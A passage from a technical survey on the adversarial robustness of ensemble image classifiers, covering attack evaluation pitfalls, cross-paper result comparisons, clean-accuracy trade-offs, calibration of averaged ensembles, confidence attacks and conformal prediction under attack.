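The final CIFAR-10 figure comes from 100 images, so its standard error is about three percentage points, far too small to explain a fall from 61.8% to 11.3%. The recognisable features in the perturbations were poor evidence of robustness, since the defence failed despite them.

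Attacks can also contain errors. In an earlier version of the re-evaluation, a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, a co-author of the defence, found the mistake. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and tested the defence on them with a separate program.

### When AutoAttack is enough

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of "Ensemble everything everywhere" by about 50 points on CIFAR-10, but its error is usually much smaller for leading single networks. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), a combination of 17 attacks lowered the robust accuracy of top-ranked CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.99 points more than AutoAttack did. Such models seldom have random components or unusual ways of combining outputs. An ensemble that averages its members'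 outputs without adding noise resembles these models more than it resembles "Ensemble everything everywhere", although its members' gradients can still conflict.

Ranking defences at a single perturbation budget can also be misleading. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026) examined the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed budget. When they varied the budget for Euclidean perturbations, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places. When they varied the pixel budget, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

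The same thing happens with ensembles. In the DVERGE results described earlier, the eight-member ensemble that combined DVERGE with adversarial training was more accurate than the one that used adversarial training alone at a budget of 0.01, but less accurate at 0.03.

### MORA and Guo and colleagues' comparison

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) designed *MORA*, an attack specifically for ensembles. They found that the best attacks of the time made ensemble defences look considerably more robust than they were, partly because these ensembles are difficult to attack with gradient-based methods. MORA reweights the members' gradients during the attack. In the three-member example, giving the first member a weight of zero would produce the direction that fools the ensemble.

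Guo and colleagues included MORA in their comparison of eight training methods. They trained eight ResNet-20 members with each method and attacked the ensembles at a budget of 0.03. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoPGD | MORA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEOAP | 55.72 | 53.00 | 52.00 | 48.32 | 47.88 |
| ADP with adversarial training | 55.48 | 46.80 | 44.19 | 42.90 | 42.17 |
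| TRS | 39.35 | 37.45 | 36.69 | 32.83 | 32.59 |
| ADP with iGAT | 19.99 | 18.00 | 17.26 | 12.37 | 12.09 |
| DVERGE | 28.54 | 4.83 | 2.25 | 2.87 | 1.75 |
| PDD | 23.75 | 14.90 | 5.57 | 9.53 | 1.00 |
| ADP | 23.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GAL | 12.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

PDD uses dropout to make the members' internal features differ. Like GAL and plain ADP, it had no adversarial training in these tests.

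For the four most robust ensembles, MORA came within 0.8 points of the full AutoAttack suite and found several points' worth of errors that twenty-step PGD had missed. But it was weaker than AutoPGD against DVERGE and PDD, so an attack designed for ensembles is useful alongside a general one but can't replace it.

The choice of attack changes the comparison between methods. Under FGSM, AdvEOAP and adversarially trained ADP are almost equal, but AdvEOAP is 5.7 points ahead under AutoAttack. Plain ADP also scores higher than ADP with iGAT under FGSM, although plain ADP has no robustness to PGD.

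The number of attack steps can matter just as much. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.2, the DVERGE ensemble's accuracy was 74.9% under FGSM, 34.8% after twenty steps of PGD and 5.8% after forty. AutoPGD reduced it to almost zero.

Another test by Guo and colleagues shows that PGD can easily go slightly wrong. They multiplied the ensemble's average logits by each whole number from 1 to 8, ran the attack each time and kept the lowest accuracy. This rescaling doesn't change any prediction, but it lowered AdvEOAP's accuracy from 53.00% under twenty-step PGD to 49.53%. The accuracy of ADP with iGAT fell from 18.00% to 10.69%, below its accuracy under AutoAttack.

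A probable explanation is that larger logits concentrate the attack on the leading wrong class. If three wrong classes have logits of 1.5, 1 and 0, the leading one gets 55% of the weight that the cross-entropy gradient gives to wrong classes. Multiplying all the logits by four raises that share to 88%. Scaling the logits too far would make the gradient vanish.

### The same methods in three papers

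The results for several methods differ greatly between papers, even though all the figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 members:

| | Deng and Mu | Guo and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.53% | 0.00%, or 42.17% with adversarial training | 36.05% |
| GAL | 36.76% | 0.00% | 34.70% |
| DVERGE | 39.20% | 1.75% | 44.27% |
| TRS | 9.10% | 32.59% | 39.06% |
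| ADP with iGAT | 40.36% | 12.09% | – |
| Number of members | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Budget | 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.031 |

The budgets can't explain the large gaps. As a decimal, 8/255 is 0.0314, so Guo and colleagues gave the attacker a slightly smaller budget than the others did, which should have raised their scores. The number of members doesn't explain the gaps either. Deng and Mu also used eight, and their scores for ADP and GAL are within about two points of those that Li and colleagues obtained with three.

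The lack of adversarial training explains the zero scores. Guo and colleagues state that they trained their GAL and plain ADP ensembles without it, while Li and colleagues added it to both methods. Deng and Mu's scores of about 36% would be hard to reach without adversarial training.

Ordinary adversarial training probably also explains the gap between Guo and colleagues' 4.8% accuracy for DVERGE under PGD and Deng and Mu's 41.4%. Guo and colleagues describe DVERGE itself as adversarial training because its members train on altered images made from one another. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, an eight-member ensemble with this training alone was 10.7% accurate under PGD at 0.03, which is closer to Guo and colleagues' result. With ordinary adversarial training as well, accuracy was 40.8%, which is closer to Deng and Mu's.

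For TRS, the order is reversed, and Deng and Mu report by far the lowest score. Their 9.10% is plausible for TRS without adversarial training, because in the original paper a three-member ensemble of this kind was only 15.1% accurate under PGD at the smaller budget of 0.02. Guo and colleagues measured 37.45% under PGD at 0.03, which would be surprisingly high without adversarial training. They may have added it, but their description of TRS mentions only the gradient and smoothness penalties.

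The results for ADP with iGAT are the hardest to reconcile. Deng and Mu found that iGAT raised ADP's robust accuracy by 4.8 points, but Guo and colleagues found that the version with iGAT scored 30 points below the version without it, despite training for 480 epochs instead of 250. Both papers used eight members, nearly the same budget and ADP with adversarial training as the starting point.

A stronger attack can't explain this, because Guo and colleagues' iGAT ensemble was only 20.0% accurate even under FGSM. Their implementation or settings are a more likely cause. They list $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.5$ for the method, the same values as for ADP's own penalty. If they also used these values for iGAT's two added terms, the weights were much lower than the 5 and 10 that Deng and Mu used. Neither result is a reliable estimate of iGAT's effect until someone reproduces it with the original code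 and settings.

Smaller differences could come from the optimiser or from how the members' outputs are combined. Li and colleagues trained ADP, GAL and TRS for 150 epochs with one Adam optimiser shared by all the members. They trained DVERGE, LAFED, FASTEN and their own method, CEAT, for 120 epochs with a separate SGD optimiser for each member. The methods with separate optimisers all scored higher under AutoAttack, so part of their advantage may come from the training setup rather than the methods themselves. Guo and colleagues average the members' logits, whereas the other two papers average probabilities.

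The table is therefore weak evidence for a general ranking of these methods. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, but only if every method used the same adversarial training.

### One larger network at equal cost

An ensemble uses several times the computation of one member, so a fair test compares it with a larger network. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, made this comparison on CIFAR-10 with Wide ResNets, which are much larger than ResNet-20. All the models in the table below trained on equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images. The accuracies are for PGD with 500 steps and a budget of 8/255:

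| Model | Approximate relative size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 44% |
| One wider network | 2 | 47% |
| Two networks trained separately | 2 | 47% |
| Two networks trained jointly | 2 | 52% |

Combining two separately trained networks was no better than widening one. The five-point advantage came from attacking the pair's average prediction during training and minimising the loss of that average. Because the two networks share this loss, each can learn to compensate for the other's errors.

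Joint training also allows individual members to be very weak. In one jointly trained ensemble of four, the members classified between 49.0% and 79.1% of unaltered images correctly, while the ensemble classified 87.6% correctly. Under attack, the members' accuracy ranged from 23.7% to 43.9%.

The size of the joint ensemble's advantage is uncertain, because Grefenstette and colleagues ran their strongest attack only on the ensemble of four and its members. That attack used the mean of the members' losses and avoided the softmax, which could mask the gradient. It lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 52% under twenty steps of PGD to 49.7%. This is less than three points above the wider network's 47%, even though the ensemble is about twice as large. The wider network might also have lost accuracy under a stronger attack.

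Later comparisons are mixed. Among the boosted ensembles described earlier, the MRBoost ensemble beat a single larger network by about two points, while Abernethy and colleagues' ensemble of five ResNet-20s only matched one. Any advantage at equal compute seems to be a few points at most and to depend on how the members are trained. These comparisons used PGD, so even that advantage might not hold under AutoAttack.

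The best single networks are far more robust than the small ensembles described so far. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues described the 72% originally claimed for "Ensemble everything everywhere" as close to or above the state of the art on CIFAR-10. That puts the best genuine results at roughly 70%, while AdvEOAP reached 47.88% and CEAT 51.75%. A designer who can use a large network therefore has a better option than a small ensemble. The gap doesn't show that ensembling is inefficient, because the leading networks are many times larger than eight ResNet-20s and often train on extra images.

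### Plain ensembles in intrusion detection

Outside image classification, too, an ensemble can be less robust than some of its members. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested classifiers that label network traffic records as normal or malicious. Using 6.3 million records, the study computed eight attacks against one neural network and then tried them on fifteen models. An attack succeeded if it made malicious traffic look normal.

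Alatawi built three ensembles from nine of the best models on unaltered data. One used a majority vote, another averaged probabilities, and the third trained a further classifier on the members' outputs. Alatawi measured balanced accuracy, which gives normal and malicious traffic equal weight, on a test set that included attacked records. The ensembles averaged 0.87, slightly above the nine members' average of 0.85. The best member, a set of boosted decision trees called LGBM, scored 0.91, and a small neural network scored 0.89.

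The members probably share weaknesses, since most are tree-based models and several lost similar amounts of accuracy under attack. The network used to compute the attacks was also one of the nine members, which gave the attacker direct access to part of each ensemble.

The results also fit the earlier arithmetic on voting. If each member fails more than half the time, combining them can make failure more likely. PGD and FGSM each succeeded against most of the fifteen models more than 80% of the time, and against the ensembles 98% and 95% of the time. Two attacks that transferred poorly between models succeeded against the ensembles only 13% and 9% of the time.

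Adversarial training made a much larger difference. An ensemble of adversarially trained LGBM models reduced the average success rate of the attacks to 3%. Alatawi also scored the models from 0 to 1 on an index that combines classification performance with resistance to attack. The ensemble scored 0.98, but a single adversarially trained LGBM scored 0.95, so ensembling added little.

Both figures may overstate the protection against new attacks, because the models learned to recognise attacked records as a separate class and were tested on the same eight attacks used in training. Alatawi also altered the numerical features of the traffic records directly, without checking whether real network traffic could produce the altered values. None of the attacks targeted the finished ensemble, so it could still fail under adaptive attacks, as image classifiers did.

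## Effects on clean accuracy and calibration

Adversarial training usually lowers an ensemble's accuracy on clean images, and averaging several members usually lowers the ensemble's confidence on them.

### Why robustness tends to cost clean accuracy

A classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak features, but an attacker can reverse weak features with small changes to the input. Deng and Mu cite a theorem by Tsipras and colleagues that formalizes this for an artificial dataset with two classes. Each input has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, which matches the class with probability $p$. It also has many weak features, each consisting of random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a small amount $\eta$ towards the true class.

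With 3,000 weak features and $\eta=0.055$, a classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.11, makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so the same classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.11 can't reverse the strong feature. For any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, an attacker with this budget limits robust accuracy to

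$$\frac{\delta p}{1-p}$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier can reach using only the strong feature, the limit rises to 95%.

The theorem covers only this kind of data. The distances between CIFAR-10 classes, described earlier, suggest that natural images don't force the same choice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy and robustness to attack rose together across 326 ImageNet classifiers. But those models differ in size, design and training data, any of which can improve both. In 11 matched pairs of models, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 74%, while accuracy under attack, as a share of clean accuracy, rose from 12% to 52%.

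Adversarial training seems to lower clean accuracy more in small networks. It lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network by 8 points, while in the DVERGE tests it lowered that of an ensemble of eight ResNet-20 members by 15 points.

### Clean accuracy of iGAT and CEAT

These are the clean accuracies of Deng and Mu's eight-member ensembles, in per cent, before and after adding iGAT:

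| Original method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, maximum | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.14 → 84.96 | 80.08 → 80.72 | 60.46 → 60.17 | 56.20 → 56.29 |
| DVERGE | 85.12 → 85.48 | 84.89 → 85.27 | 63.09 → 63.14 | 61.20 → 61.54 |
| SoE | 82.19 → 81.05 | 82.36 → 81.19 | 62.60 → 63.19 | 62.62 → 63.02 |
| CLDL | 84.15 → 85.05 | 83.69 → 83.73 | 58.09 → 59.63 | 55.51 → 56.91 |

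Clean accuracy rose with iGAT in 13 of the 16 comparisons, usually by less than a percentage point. iGAT therefore doesn't sacrifice clean accuracy for robustness, except perhaps with SoE on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell by more than a point with either combiner.

ADP's clean-accuracy gain of 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 is the largest. About half of it depends on the penalty on wrong-class scores, which also applies to unaltered images that the ensemble misclassifies. Every allocation rule in the ablation gave higher clean accuracy than the original ADP, ranging from 82.45% when the weakest member got each altered image to 83.51% with the hard rule. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the ablation has no ensemble that continued training with ADP alone.

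ADP is also the method most sensitive to the combiner in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, taking the maximum of the members' scores instead of the average lowers its clean accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 1.9 for DVERGE. This is probably because ADP's members put their wrong-class scores on different classes. Averaging dilutes those scores, while the maximum keeps the highest one for every class.

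Two weights in CEAT set the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A larger $\lambda$ makes training favour the true label more strongly on unaltered images, and a larger $\mu$ increases the penalty on changes under attack. With $\lambda=5$ and $\mu=1$, Li and colleagues obtained 89.14% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Swapping the two values lowered clean accuracy to 85.74% and raised robust accuracy to 51.75%. On CIFAR-100, the swap lowered clean accuracy from 63.90% to 59.90% and raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points.

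If all errors are equally serious, the better setting depends on how many inputs are attacks. On CIFAR-10, switching to the more robust setting lowers accuracy by 3.4 points on unaltered images and raises it by 5.0 points on attacked ones, so it reduces total errors only if attacks make up more than 40% of inputs. On CIFAR-100, the break-even share is 53%. For a system that is rarely attacked, the more robust setting is justified only if errors under attack are much more serious than ordinary errors.

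Improving robustness doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of the six earlier methods ranged from 79.64% for GAL to 86.94% for LAFED. Adding CEAT's weighted terms to GAL raised its clean accuracy to 82.42% and gave it the largest gain under AutoAttack. The same terms made ADP and TRS more robust but lowered their clean accuracy by 0.6 and 1.1 points.

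### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average confidence.

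Suppose a network gives 60 images a confidence of 0.95 and gets 54 of them right, or 90%. It gives another 40 images a confidence of 0.65 and gets 30 right, or 75%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.10$, or 7%. The network's average confidence is 83% and its overall accuracy is 84%, so comparing only these totals would hide its overconfidence on the first group and underconfidence on the second.

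The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *V-ECE* (2026) splits this kind of absolute calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which add up to the total. In the example, overconfidence contributes 3 points and underconfidence 4.

A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for spotting errors. For example, a network that gives every image a confidence of 0.84 and is right 84% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

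### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose three members each give their preferred class 0.9 in a two-class problem and are right 90% of the time. Each is perfectly calibrated. If their errors are independent, there are two kinds of outcome:

| Members' predictions | How often | Average's confidence | Average's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 73% | 0.90 | 99.9% |
| Two against one | 27% | 0.63 | 90% |

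The ensemble is right 97.2% of the time, but its average confidence is only 83%. Its ECE is 14%, all from underconfidence. If the members always agreed, the ensemble's confidence would be 90% and it would be right 90% of the time, so the underconfidence comes entirely from their diversity.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved a general version for two classes. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to one of the classes, and let $Y$ be 1 if that class is the true one and 0 otherwise. Their deviation from calibration is

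$$\mathrm{DC}(p)=\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-p)^2-p(1-p)\right]$$

It is zero for a calibrated model, and negative values indicate underconfidence. For $K$ equally weighted members,

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_{i}\mathrm{DC}(p_i)-\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i-p_j)^2\right]$$

The subtracted term is twice the ambiguity of the members' probabilities. The disagreement that lowers an ensemble's squared loss therefore also lowers its confidence. If calibrated members disagree at all, their average is underconfident by this measure. In the three-member example, the measure is −0.077. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows more generally that combining calibrated scores usually doesn't preserve calibration.

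If members make errors independently, Bayes' rule gives the right confidence. When each member has 9-to-1 odds of being right, three in agreement give odds of 729 to 1, or a confidence of 0.999, and a two-to-one split gives 9 to 1, or 0.9. The same calculation gives far too much confidence when members share errors. If the three always agreed, they would be right only 90% of the time, but the calculated confidence would be 0.999.

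*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which combined language models through a posterior probability, seems to have had a similar problem. The ensemble's average confidence was 99.1%, but its accuracy was 76.9%. The models had agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent. If ensemble members share weaknesses under attack, combining them with Bayes' rule would produce overconfidence in the same way.

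### Temperature scaling of ensembles

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training by dividing the logits by a constant $T$. Values above 1 lower the model's confidence, and values below 1 raise it. Designers usually choose $T$ to minimise the cross-entropy on separate validation images. The same correction works on an averaged prediction, by raising each class's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

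In the three-member example, applying a temperature of 0.3 to the average raises its confidence from 0.90 to 0.999 when the members agree and from 0.63 to 0.86 when they split. The ECE falls from 14% to about 1%. Scaling each member by its own best temperature before averaging would change nothing, because the members are already calibrated.

Rahaman and Thiery found the same pattern with ResNets on CIFAR-100:

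| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Individual members | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Average of these members | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Individual members, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Average of the scaled members | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Average of the unscaled members, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% |

The unscaled members were overconfident, so averaging improved calibration. Once the members were nearly calibrated, averaging made calibration six times worse. Most early papers on deep ensembles studied overconfident members, so averaging became known for improving calibration in general.

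Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. A single network had an ECE of 7.3%. Averaging raised it to 12.4% with four members and 13.9% with 15. Scaling after averaging lowered it to about 3%.

Later results mostly agree about the order of the steps. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) found that scaling each member's temperature separately worsened the calibration of an averaged ensemble of four Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. Choosing one temperature for the whole ensemble improved calibration on three tasks, often only modestly, and could worsen it on a fourth, graph classification with a small dataset.

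*Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) reports that averaging improved calibration more consistently than temperature scaling did, and that scaling before averaging did much worse on one dataset. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasting, averaging made ensembles underconfident, which temperature scaling largely corrected.

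Designers can also let the members stay overconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt stopped training when the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving, instead of stopping each member at its individual best. The members trained longer and generally became less well calibrated, but the ensemble's calibration improved on three tasks and stayed the same on the fourth. Temperature scaling then gave no significant further benefit.

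### Does adversarial training improve calibration?

The evidence on deep ensembles comes from members with ordinary training. When members are adversarially trained, the effect of averaging their predictions depends on how confident they are after training.

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the average calibration error was 19% for the robust models and 67% for the others. Under PGD, it was 27% and 68%. The robust models were also better calibrated under Square Attack.

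The 67% figure is too high to be a standard ECE. Ordinary networks classify about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a network with that accuracy and an average confidence of at least 95% can't have an ECE above 10%. Grabinski and colleagues define a family of calibration errors, some of which give extra weight to the worst-calibrated predictions. Their averages may come from one of those, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

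Hesse and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction. In their 11 matched pairs on ImageNet, adversarial training raised the calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0068. This is weak evidence because the increase met only the loosest of their three significance thresholds, $p<0.2$. They also found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration across all 326 models. Their measure combines two kinds of calibration error on unaltered images, so its values aren't comparable with those of Grabinski and colleagues.

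The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Grabinski and colleagues note that adversarially trained models are consistently less overconfident on clean data, but aren't always better calibrated. Lowering confidence improves calibration only until confidence matches accuracy. Suppose an ordinary network is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 98%, and adversarial training lowers its accuracy to 85% and its confidence to 75%. The network is now underconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 3 points to 10.

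One of the robust models, an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks, was underconfident when right and about as confident when wrong. Averaging members that already make low-confidence predictions would produce this pattern, but a single example can't establish the cause.

The ECE is also difficult to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, as Grabinski and colleagues warn, and most of the small ensembles described earlier fall below that level under AutoAttack. If an attack fools a network on nearly every image, the ECE is roughly the network's average confidence in its wrong answers.

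The AUROC avoids this problem because it measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports an AUROC of 86.8% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for an adversarially trained Wide ResNet and 77.7% under twenty-step PGD, so the network's confidence is still informative under attack. Grabinski and colleagues found that ordinary networks under PGD are on average more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Under Square Attack, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well in ordinary networks as in robust ones, which suggests that some of the benefit of adversarial training is specific to attacks like those used in training.

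Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that inputs that are easy to attack are more likely to have badly calibrated predictions. Their method softens each example's training label by an amount that depends on how easily an attack on that example succeeds. They report that it improves calibration for both single networks and ensembles.

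### What ADP and iGAT should do to confidence

Few papers on ensemble defences report calibration, on either clean or attacked images. Deng and Mu report only accuracies in their main comparisons, as do Li and colleagues. In CEAT, "calibrating distance regularization" refers to the weighting of the loss, not to calibrated confidence. Mehrtens and colleagues studied calibration in diverse ensembles, but on corrupted images rather than attacked ones. The effects described next are therefore inferred from the training losses, not measured.

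ADP's entropy term should make an ensemble underconfident on unaltered images. With three members and the original settings, the loss is lowest when every member assigns the true class a probability of about 0.59. Pang and colleagues' ensemble was 93.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, so if it reached this optimum on test images, its confidence would be about 34 percentage points below its accuracy. The effect should be weaker in larger ensembles, since the optimal probability rises to 0.90 with eight members and the same entropy weight.

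The determinant can make correct predictions under attack look very uncertain. In the earlier example, an attack pushes each of three members towards a different wrong class. Their average prediction is still correct, but its confidence is only 0.3. A system that rejects uncertain predictions would discard the correct answers that ADP had preserved.

iGAT's penalty should mainly reduce confidence in wrong answers, because it applies only when the ensemble errs. This would help to correct overconfidence under attack. It can also distort the confidence of correct answers on images that look alike but have different labels.

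Suppose 70% of such images are cats and 30% are dogs, and a single network has to give them all the same score $p$ for "cat". Cross-entropy leads it to the correct value, 0.7. With two classes, the penalty is an extra dose of cross-entropy on the misclassified dogs. If its relative weight is $w$, the best score becomes

$$p=\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3(1+w)}$$

At $w=1$, the network's confidence is 0.54 although it is right 70% of the time, and at $w=4/3$ its confidence falls to 0.5. The effect should be smaller in a real ensemble, because the penalty corrects only the most confident member and disappears on training images that the ensemble has learned to classify.

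The two methods could therefore produce an ensemble that is underconfident on clean images and still overconfident on attacked ones. Detecting this would require measuring calibration separately on clean and attacked images.

### Attacks on confidence

Robust accuracy measures only whether predicted labels are correct, so it misses attacks that change a model's confidence without changing the label. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies these attacks, which can cause harm wherever a system uses confidence to decide what to do next, such as whether to ask a person.

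Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, describe an attack that keeps the answer correct while making the network as unsure as possible. It searches for the perturbation that minimises

$$\ell\left(f(x+\delta),y\right)+\lambda\,\ell\left(f(x+\delta),u\right)$$

where $u$ gives every class the same probability. The first term keeps the true class on top and the second flattens the prediction. With ten classes and $\lambda=5$, the lowest loss gives the true class 0.25 and every other class 0.083. In their example from ImageNet, the attack lowered a network's confidence in a correctly recognised Samoyed dog from 40.1% to 2.3%.

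An attacker can easily lower an averaging ensemble's confidence without changing its prediction by fooling a single member. If three members each give the true class a probability of 0.9 and the attack makes one of them give 0.1, the average falls to about 0.63. With eight members, it falls only to 0.8. A defence such as EED, which keeps running members until the average is confident enough, would also use more computation on the attacked images.

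Good calibration on ordinary inputs doesn't prevent these attacks. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested the confidence that language models state in words, and one method that greatly improved their calibration also made them more vulnerable. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, 2025) note a similar risk for Bayesian models, where an attacker can target the whole predictive distribution. Their training method replaces the single worst attack with a probability distribution over attacks.

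Bad calibration can also make a model look robust, as in the background section's example of gradients that round to zero. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that an attacker can often undo this effect by choosing a temperature on validation data before computing the attack. This greatly reduced the measured robustness of overconfident models. It worked less well on underconfident models, whose temperature has to lie between 0 and 1 and was harder to find. Averaged ensembles may well be underconfident, so evaluators should try several temperatures, as Guo and colleagues did when they rescaled the logits of AdvEOAP.

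### Recalibration and conformal prediction under attack

A temperature chosen on unaltered images can also improve calibration on images with random noise. When Rahaman and Thiery tested their CIFAR-10 ensemble on images with Gaussian noise, temperature scaling after averaging the members' predictions lowered the ECE from 15.1% to 1.7%.

Attacks are harder to correct for because they can make an underconfident ensemble overconfident. Suppose the ensemble in the earlier example has a confidence of 0.70 on some attacked images but classifies only 45% of them correctly. The temperature of 0.3 that corrects its underconfidence on clean images would raise that confidence to 0.94. No single temperature can raise confidence on clean images and lower it on attacked images with the same scores.

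Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes that should contain the true one at a chosen rate. For a target of 90%, the split version works as follows:

1. Set aside calibration images that played no part in training, for example 99 of them.
2. For each one, compute the score $1-f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class.
3. Take the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the threshold $Q$.
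4. For a new image, return every class with a probability of at least $1-Q$.

If $Q$ is 0.8 and the model gives four classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. The method works for any model, including an averaging ensemble. Underconfidence doesn't break the guarantee, because the threshold adjusts to the model's scores.

The guarantee holds only if new images statistically resemble the calibration images. An attack lowers the true class's probability, so the true class drops out of the set more often than the target allows. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies the simple remedy of attacking the calibration images too. This raises the calibration scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

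If the calibration attack matches the attack on new images, the usual guarantee applies again. When the strength of the real attack is unknown, Qian and Xing aim for a range instead, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%. A stronger calibration attack moves the range of attack strengths that the method can handle upwards, without making that range wider. To a first approximation, its width is

$$\frac{\beta}{\|\nabla f\|\,g}$$

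where $\beta$ is the tolerance, here 3 points, $\|\nabla f\|$ is the sensitivity of the true-class probability to the input, and $g$ is the density of true-class probabilities near the threshold. A less sensitive network therefore keeps its coverage over a wider range of attacks. Calibrating for strong attacks has a cost on ordinary images, where the sets are larger than necessary. Qian and Xing found that adversarial training makes the sets smaller, so it can reduce this cost.

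Qian and Xing used the one-step FGSM attack throughout their experiments, partly because it let them test many attack strengths on several datasets. Coverage could be lower under PGD or an attack aimed at the prediction sets themselves. They also cite an ensemble method by Scholten and Günnemann that trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions. The resulting prediction sets are provably robust to both attacks on new inputs and tampering with the training data.
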